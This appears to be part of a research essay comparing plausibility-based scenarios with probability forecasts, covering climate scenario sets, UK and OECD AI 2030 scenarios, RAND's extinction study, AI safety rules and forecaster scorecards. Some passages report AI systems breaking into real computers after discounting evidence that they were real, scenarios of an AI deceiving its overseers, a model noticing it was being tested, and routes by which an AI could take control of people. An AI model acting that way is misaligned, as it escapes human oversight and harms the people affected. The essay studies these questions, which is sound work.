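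The lack of a threshold also makes the choice of participants more important. The work began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023, which 78 people attended in person or online by ScenarioMIP's count. Pielke Jr. notes that even the proposal to prescribe only plausible scenarios did not have unanimous support there. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke also counts 44 authors on the design paper and 29 creators of the accompanying dataset, 16 of whom work at one or both of two institutes in Austria and Germany. Van Vuuren and colleagues can answer that an advisory group of about 80 people reviewed an early draft and that two rounds of open review followed. That review was much broader than the vetting of the NanoFutures scenes, but reviewers given no number can only say that a pathway feels too high or too low.

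Ho's survey offers one way to see how far opinion has moved. In 2016 and 2017, the typical expert gave an even chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed 58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The highest scenario in the new set reaches roughly 55 billion, about a third above today's level of a little over 40 billion. About half of the surveyed experts therefore thought emissions were more likely than not to exceed what the designers now treat as the plausible maximum. The comparison is rough, but it is possible only because the experts gave probabilities instead of just calling the old scenarios plausible.

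People may misread the Medium scenario next, because of its name and its middle position. In it, the policies of 2025 continue for the rest of the century, and the paper warns against considering it the "most likely" outcome.

### The Hamburg plausibility assessments

CLICCS, a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, also judges futures by plausibility but publishes a procedure for doing so. Its *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, published in 2021, 2023 and 2024, aims to identify futures that are "not merely possible but also plausible" (CLICCS 2023).

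The assessors first define a future precisely. The main one is deep decarbonisation, in which the world's net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero by 2050. They then examine social drivers, such as climate lawsuits, protest movements, company behaviour and consumption, and ask whether each moves the world towards or away from that future. The 2023 edition combined this with an assessment of physical processes in a single framework, which CLICCS's *How the Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook corresponds to other global assessments* describes. The cluster's own social and natural scientists make the judgements with colleagues.

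The 2021 edition started from published scenarios in which emissions in 2050 range from zero to double the current level. According to a summary by DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, it used technical, economic and social evidence to narrow that range. It concluded that deep decarbonisation by 2050 was not plausible. The latest edition, the *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024* (2024), reaches the same conclusion and finds no overall shift since the previous one. It also uses nine case studies from around the world to examine what makes sustainable adaptation to climate change plausible.

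The procedure has an advantage over ScenarioMIP's because a critic can dispute a particular driver, for example by arguing that the assessors underrate climate lawsuits and explaining what difference that would make. The two groups also test different things. For its lowest scenario, ScenarioMIP asked how fast emissions could fall after 2030 if governments became much more ambitious, within the limits of technology and cost. The Hamburg group asks whether society is moving that way. A pathway could therefore be plausible by ScenarioMIP's definition but not by the Hamburg group's.

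The Hamburg verdict still leaves out how unlikely deep decarbonisation by 2050 is, which is what an investor would most want to know. The verdict was the same in 2021 and 2024, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the chance halved, doubled or stayed the same. The assessors could keep their procedure and add a rough probability at the end.

### What is peculiar to climate

Climate researchers lost less by leaving out probabilities than researchers in many other fields would, because they could still use physics to estimate some of them. Once someone chooses an emissions pathway, a climate model can produce a range of temperatures with probabilities attached. Wigley and Raper found that uncertainty about emissions and uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds had similar effects on projected warming, so withholding the likelihoods of emissions pathways left only part of the uncertainty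 unquantified. No comparable theory connects the growth of AI systems' abilities to the chance that people lose control of them.

Emissions are also easy to check, because governments and researchers estimate them every year and anyone can compare the coal use projected in RCP8.5 with the coal that power stations burn. Even so, about fifteen years passed between the publication of RCP8.5 and the decision to drop emissions that high from the main set of scenarios. Part of the delay was reasonable, since renewable energy became much cheaper during that time, and climate policies that the high scenarios had encouraged helped make those scenarios less likely. A misleading scenario could last longer in a field without yearly measurements to check it against.

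Two other developments in the record would probably occur with any influential scenarios, whatever their subject, if readers have money to spend or policies to choose. Readers needed likelihoods, so they supplied their own, either by weighting every scenario equally or by treating the most prominent one as the default. The designers of the new set also had to judge likelihood themselves to choose its upper limit.

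It is harder to say whether publishing probabilities would have prevented the trouble, because the IPCC never issued a version of the same scenarios with probabilities to compare. Some researchers might have kept using RCP8.5 whatever its stated probability, because it gives clear results. A plain statement that it was near the top of the range for a world without climate policy might have helped as much as a number. Probabilities published in 2000 could also have been badly wrong, since few people then expected solar power to become so cheap. Schneider was right that readers would assign their own probabilities, but the record cannot show how accurate experts' estimates would have been.

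## AI scenario reports and risk rules that rely on plausibility

Governments have begun to plan for AI much as the IPCC planned for emissions, using sets of scenarios that experts consider plausible, without assigning probabilities. These scenarios describe 2030, but AI has changed so quickly that readers can already check parts of them. Companies and lawmakers writing safety rules face a related problem, because they must decide which dangers a developer has to prepare for when none of those dangers has happened yet.

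### Five British scenarios from 2023

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures. The office, which advises ministers, developed them quickly in 2023 to inform an international summit on AI safety that November. Unusually, its officials defined "plausible". It meant that the experts they consulted "generally felt these scenarios could happen", which is acceptance by a relevant group. They also wanted each scenario to be coherent, with outcomes that fit together and a story that explains how the world got there.

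More than 70 people from universities, companies and government contributed. The officials grouped 27 uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They defined two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes with one another and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

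This procedure is more orderly than the vetting of the NanoFutures scenes, but a few judgements can greatly change the result. If a group decides that two outcomes can't occur together, it discards all eight combinations that contain both. Four such decisions can reduce 32 combinations to 13.

Such judgements can change quickly. In 2023 the experts thought that unsafe systems fitted best with low use of AI, because people and businesses would be unlikely to trust them. In GO-Science's new set of scenarios, published in 2026, the least secure one has heavy use, because countries and companies race each other and dismiss warnings. Both stories are coherent, and the second just adds a reason why people might use unsafe systems.

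The vote was meant to find diverse and interesting scenarios. That is sensible for a workshop, but it means that a scenario's place in the final five is no evidence that it is more probable than any of the eight that lost.

The officials left out any largely favourable future, although they stressed that one was plausible. They also assumed in all five scenarios that the UK government would introduce no new policies, which lets a department add its own policy and see what changes. Yet GO-Science wrote that "it is implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030, so by its own account every scenario includes an implausible assumption. That does little harm in a test of policies, but a reader who took the five scenarios as the range of plausible futures would get too gloomy a picture.

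The experts disagreed most clearly about a scenario called "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". In it, a company launches a system that it describes as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at least as well as people at most mental tasks. Some experts thought the scenario's most extreme outcomes were implausible by 2030, while others found it plausible enough to plan for. The officials kept the scenario. That was probably right, since preparing for a danger that never comes usually does less harm than being surprised by one. But this argument is about consequences, so it doesn't settle which experts were right about plausibility.

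The officials also had to judge likelihood to separate the scenarios from the "wildcards", which were more radical outcomes such as a popular movement to opt out of AI. They described the wildcards as possible but not likely by 2030.

GO-Science also commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of the five scenarios. Participants saw AI's disruption of the workforce as inevitable, which is a strong claim about probability. They had mixed views on "Knife Edge" and on "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than expected. Some found "AI Disappoints" realistic because earlier technologies had been overhyped. The workshops took place after the scenarios had been selected, so participants could comment on them but not replace them.

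### Four paths from the OECD

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) considered only how capable AI might become. They described four scenarios they thought plausible: progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate. They gave no probabilities because they thought the future too uncertain. They judged plausibility from published research, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine technical experts, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios.

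They kept all four paths because the evidence was insufficient to discount any of them. This is a weak test, since it requires only that a path be consistent with present knowledge. A path can pass it with high plausibility but almost no belief, in Dempster and Shafer's sense of those terms.

The researchers gave some positive support for the paths, including a historical comparison for each. The speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster. These examples show that technologies can develop in each of these ways, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose only one example for each path. Someone could make a crude first estimate of how likely AI progress is to stall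 by taking a few dozen technologies that had improved quickly for ten years and counting how many stalled in the next five.

Hobbs and colleagues also listed arguments for and against each path. Their arguments against a stall were that further scaling and training were "still likely to deliver at least some incremental improvement" and that some useful new algorithms would probably appear by 2030. By this reasoning, a complete standstill was unlikely, but they defined a stall broadly enough to include small gains.

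In the interviews, the researchers asked the experts what level of AI performance they expected by 2030, and the answers matched the two middle paths, slower progress and continued progress. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and for some that range included AI that surpasses people. The paper's summary reports that the experts had little confidence in their predictions and agreed that the evidence could not rule out any of the four paths, but it omits what they expected. A minister who read only the summary would miss information that is useful for dividing a budget among four sets of preparations.

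The summary already mentions the experts' doubts and could have reported what they expected too. Leaving that out protects readers from too much confidence in the middle paths by withholding a reason to think those paths more likely. The omission has a reasonable defence, because the group had only nine people, who did not trust their own predictions much, and ministers who knew what the experts expected might have prepared only for the middle paths.

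### The lower bound moved

In June 2026, four months after the OECD paper, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first British set. The lowest case in each of the three sets indicates the least progress its writers were willing to consider.

| Scenario set | Information from | Lowest case for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | 2023 | AI has improved somewhat, but still makes factual mistakes, struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close human oversight |
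| Hobbs and colleagues | Up to October 2025 | The best systems closely resemble those of 2025 and succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours |
| GO-Science, second set | Up to the first half of 2026 | The best systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026 and write nearly all code |

The OECD's four-hour figure for 2030, on the path where progress stalls, was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. Its researchers had taken the length of software task that AI could manage at the time and doubled it, to allow for a little more progress before the stall. But GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that put the length at about 12 hours that month, three times the OECD's figure.

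The same measurements put the figure at about four minutes in March 2024. Task length therefore grew 180-fold in 23 months, from four minutes to 12 hours, which is a doubling roughly every three months. Comparing two individual results can exaggerate a trend, but this is much faster than the doubling every seven months that the OECD's extrapolation for software assumed. GO-Science rightly warns that these are software tasks, that the AI fails at about half of them, and that success at them does not imply the same independence in other work. The stalled path's predictions about robots or social skills could still come true, but its prediction about software could do so only if AI got worse.

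GO-Science explained that its lowest case was not an absolute minimum, and it did not call a plateau implausible. Its officials may have believed that progress could stop but thought a slowdown more useful for planning, though readers can't tell whether this was their view. If both groups had published probabilities, readers could see whether the chance of a plateau had fallen from, say, 10% to 1%, or whether the two groups had disagreed all along.

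Three years of measurements gave the officials good reason to replace their lowest case for 2030, in which AI struggles with complex reasoning. This suggests that more data can resolve some uncertainty about the future, although the officials wrote, in explaining why they use scenarios, that "uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

### Likelihood in the 2026 update

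The new set has five scenarios. They are based on six uncertainties because the officials now treated job losses separately from the use of AI. Progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Thirteen government departments and agencies took part in workshops, and sixteen outside experts gave advice or reviewed drafts. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, was one of those experts, and one of the OECD's nine interviewees worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the British set. Both documents describe a wide range of futures as plausible, but because of these links, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

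GO-Science states that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope, but its key findings include several estimates. It says that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously". It also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, and AI to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth.

These findings make some scenarios more likely than others. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete to build the best systems, so anyone who expects a concentrated market must think this scenario less likely than not. In "Slow Burn", AI provides minimal economic uplift, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation about productivity. The officials write that readers should not interpret the findings as predictions, but an expectation about 2030 seems to be a prediction. They seem to have had reasonable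 views about what was likely, and stating them alongside the scenarios would have helped readers more.

The Department of Health and Social Care was one of the first users. It treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption, keeping only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It extended these to more extreme conditions, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible and complete. Relevance could justify the selection, since very capable AI would put the most strain on the department's plans. But the department also wrote that the strategic question was not whether advanced AI would exist, which amounts to giving the two slower scenarios almost no weight. Climate researchers did something similar when they treated the highest emissions pathway as the default. The choice could be expensive if a hospital trust signed a ten-year contract for services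 that arrived five years late. Considering the excluded scenarios might have alerted the trust to that risk.

### What had happened by December 2026

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

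This is faster than the OECD's accelerating path. On that path, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the doubling that follows n others takes

7 × 0.9ⁿ months

The doubling time falls to 3.5 months, half of the original seven, after six to seven doublings, which take about 35 months in total. Progress would therefore take almost three years to double in speed, while METR estimated that Anthropic's had done so within about a year of the earlier period. The two calculations don't measure quite the same thing, and METR studied only one company. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Even so, the estimate is strong evidence against a stall or slowdown beginning soon after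 2025.

It is much weaker evidence about 2030. Hobbs and colleagues noted that progress could keep speeding up until 2027 and then stop. In the UK's two slower scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so nothing that happened in 2026 could rule out that slowdown, and readers can't check it until about 2029.

They can already check some of the details. In both slower scenarios, AI systems in 2030 are still limited at producing new insights. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The lowest case therefore already looks too low for mathematics, less than six months after the scenarios were published. GO-Science could answer that the officials expected AI to do best in fields like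 mathematics, where computers can check the results, and that the limit would still apply to fields such as politics or business strategy.

Access to AI has changed less. According to GO-Science, models that anyone can download were about three months behind the best closed ones. This gap narrows in the "Open Frontier" scenario and grows to about 18 months in "Transformation Economy", in which AI replaces many office workers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the gap was still about three months, which favours neither scenario.

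The evidence about control is harder to interpret. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. In the UK's "Take-Off" scenario, an AI system conceals its goals and deceives the people overseeing it. The incidents are serious failures of control, but they are not much evidence of this kind of deception.

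The first British set can also be checked, because the officials listed turning points for 2025. In "AI Disappoints", they imagined that investors would pull out of AI and cause a brief financial crisis. GO-Science reports that outside funding for AI companies instead rose by more than 200% that year. In "AI Wild West", they imagined cheap and capable AI from authoritarian states going on sale around the world. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost system in January 2025, and Chinese companies have since led in downloadable models. One feature of "Knife Edge" also arrived early. In that scenario, evaluators in about 2030 wonder whether an AI behaves well only because it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases in one such test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2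 had considered that it might be being tested.

This record partly supports the scenario planners. In 2023 they kept a future that some of their experts found partly implausible, and part of it came true years ahead of schedule. The OECD kept an accelerating path, although its experts mostly expected slower progress. A planner who had prepared only for the expected outcome would have done worse in both cases. But the planners also kept futures in which AI progress stalled or disappointed, which became much less likely within months or a few years, and their readers had no probabilities to revise as the evidence came in.

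### RAND's test of human extinction

Three RAND researchers tested plausibility more directly in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report that examines whether AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. Michael Vermeer, the report's first author, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

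This is a good design because a single convincing scenario is enough to refute the hypothesis. The researchers were also sceptics, and if people who doubt a danger try to dismiss it and fail, that is better evidence than approval from people who were probably already sympathetic, such as the scientists who vetted the NanoFutures scenes.

The team examined whether an AI that set out to exterminate humanity could succeed through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. It concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, but it could not rule out extinction through pandemics or climate change. It also found that extinction by any of the three routes would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident. Vermeer's answer to whether AI will one day kill everyone was that "it is not absurd to say it could".

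The team chose not to ask whether an AI would ever try. It judged what would be plausible if a hostile and very capable AI existed, and mostly set aside how plausible such an AI is. It did identify four things the AI would need, including the goal of causing extinction and the ability to keep operating without human help. Since all four are necessary, extinction by these routes can be no more probable than the least likely of them. Multiplying four separate estimates would be a mistake, though, because an AI with one of these abilities would be more likely to have the others.

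Vermeer doubted that forecasts of extinction risk, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, were of much use to policymakers. But Vermeer also argued in Scientific American against shutting down AI development, on the grounds that people should not give up its benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Most people would probably accept a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction in return for better medicine, but many would refuse a one-in-ten chance. Vermeer's positive recommendations, which include fewer nuclear weapons, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety, depend much less on that probability because they would all be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

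The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had tested the wrong event. A conqueror rarely needs to kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI might take control in a similar way, perhaps helped by propaganda or by people it paid. It could then cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time, so taking control might be much easier than RAND's test suggests.

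The logical point is sound, because the chance of extinction includes the chance that people first lose control and die out later, and a study of direct attacks puts no upper limit on that chance. The historical example is less persuasive. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already defeating them and could occupy their cities, whereas the argument needs an explanation of how an AI would gain comparable power over people. RAND's list also partly covers this scenario, since it requires the AI to control important physical systems and persuade people to help.

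A reader replied that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study extinction and had never suggested that anything less would be harmless. The objection is fair to the researchers, but the wider question, which includes harms short of extinction, matters more for policy because a government would presumably want to prevent a permanent loss of control even if it didn't lead to extinction.

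The Observatory admitted that its own account was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. It wrote that the dispute "hinges on whether one thinks a particular scenario is plausible or not" and called this frustrating. People could make some progress by dividing the scenario into parts. For example, researchers can study under safe conditions whether an AI can persuade strangers to do harmful work for money, and the results should change both sides' estimates.

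### What safety rules require

Rules about dangerous AI use several different standards, and they also differ in who applies them.

| Rule | Standard | Is an estimate of likelihood required? | Who judges first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | A "plausible" danger, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Not for this test | OpenAI's staff and leaders | A committee of OpenAI's board |
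| EU AI Act | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Yes, in no fixed form | The developer | The European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Scenarios, followed by estimates of probability and severity | Yes, in numbers or words | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe | No | The developer | The state's attorney general, through the courts |

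OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses its framework to decide which dangerous abilities it will formally track in its models. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Asking for a causal path is a sensible first test. It excludes vague fears without requiring a probability that nobody could justify, and it gives critics a specific chain of events to examine. A company with limited staff might otherwise spend months arguing about whether a new danger had a 1% or a 3% chance of occurring.

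Requiring a danger to be measurable could exclude important ones, since the abilities that are hardest to test may be among the most worrying. OpenAI deals with this by keeping a second list of dangers that need more research, but these do not trigger the same safeguards. The company also has to consider likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

OpenAI's leaders make these decisions with advice from an internal safety group, so the company decides what is plausible in its own products. Its staff know the models best, but they have a reason to release them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company announced that it now uses safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Reviewers still have to decide how much remaining risk they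 will accept in order to judge whether a safety case is good enough.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring probability estimates. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show they are complying with the Act, explains how to assess the risks of the most advanced models. A company first develops scenarios of how a model could cause harm, then uses test results and other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends this order.

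The code also requires every signatory to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that considers loss of control far-fetched still has to examine it and give an estimate. Signatories must also state when they expect to build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than their existing ones, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

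A company sets its own levels of acceptable risk and does not have to use numbers for its risk estimates. It may describe a harm as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, but companies, like officials, could use the same word for very different chances. Requiring ranges such as 1–5% would make estimates easier to compare between companies, although some ranges would have little evidence behind them. Outside checks are stronger than under OpenAI's framework. The code generally expects independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

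California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks.

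"Foreseeable" is close to "plausible", since people can foresee an event without thinking it likely. But "material" may depend on how likely the event is. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell their shareholders, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and its size. A California court could interpret SB 53 the same way, but it would not have to, because the case concerned a different area of law. Until a court decides, a developer can't be sure whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is material.

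The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its risks. But the law protects good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that carefully considers a danger and wrongly decides it is immaterial would probably avoid a penalty for saying so.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one, so a forecast can trigger it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under a rule based only on observed progress, the company would not yet have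 met the threshold. METR had also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, an error that readers would have struggled to find without access to the company's data.

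## Probability forecasts about AI and how they scored

While governments were writing AI scenarios without probabilities, several groups of forecasters were estimating how likely specific events were to happen by specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to score some of the forecasts. Many of the forecasts about AI's abilities were too low, some by a wide margin.

### Calibration and the Brier score

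Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

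Individuals asked about AI have done worse. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about AI in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell that people were overconfident before the answer was known.

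Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

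(p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance scores (0.02 − 1)², or about 0.96, if it happens and 0.0004 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The rule also gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has a probability of q but states p. By their own lights, the score they should expect is

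(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. They gain nothing by exaggerating to get attention or by hedging to avoid embarrassment.

One bad score proves little, since a well-calibrated forecaster who makes fifty separate 2% forecasts should expect one of those events to happen.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have an excellent record on questions that settle within months or a few years. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

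The typical AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The numerical forecasts made this failure to agree visible, whereas a joint verdict of "unlikely but plausible" would have hidden it.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

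| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the gold medal, these figures give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Averaged over all four rows, the scores are about 0.82 and 0.58, so both groups would have done far better by giving every outcome a 50% chance. The four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to miss all of them.

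The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on the climate questions. The typical expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the typical superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster technical progress in every field, which helped their forecasts on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

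Two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

### A standing panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel includes 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). As in the tournament, the experts underestimated progress on at least one benchmark. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the typical expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the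 end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The leap was smaller than it sounds. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, the typical expert forecast 3.4 hours and the typical superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so the progress the panel had expected over eight months was nearly complete within three weeks.

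The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers, given nine months apart, on how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, so the caution that badly hurt superforecasters' scores in 2022 no longer sets them apart. Most experts still thought it would be a long time before AI outperformed skilled professionals at nearly all desk work. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened by 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050.

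Even careful forecasts can mislead when they are misreported. In one question, the panel estimated what share of its own members would eventually say that a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario best matched events. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these shares as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panellist who felt certain that progress would land between moderate and rapid might expect a quarter of colleagues to choose "rapid" without thinking that the rapid scenario had a 25% chance of coming true. After critics noticed the error, the institute corrected the wording and acknowledged the change in an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

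### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

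Todd's own forecasts were also too low. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, forecast that AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected about $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of the year, which may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

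Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. The expert panel had given a 60% chance that AI would at least help to solve one by 2040, for a much better score of 0.16. But the panel may have been just as surprised as Todd by how soon it happened. A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even if the forecaster expected the event years too late, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know how the question was framed.

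Todd attributes most of the errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, an early rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but is as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes and writes that the forecasts made from the end of 2025 onwards were more accurate.

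This scorecard is informal, because Todd chose which forecasts to include and did not calculate Brier scores for the groups. "Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that other people answered around the start of 2025, and most of their median forecasts for the year were close. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. They were 20 points too low only on a test of cybersecurity skills. They were too optimistic about repairing real software, where they expected 88% and the result was 81%. These respondents had to forecast only a year ahead, and they had just learned of the faster trend from a score of about 24% on FrontierMath. People who volunteer for such a survey probably also follow AI more closely than most economists or superforecasters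 do. Even so, they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

### AI 2027

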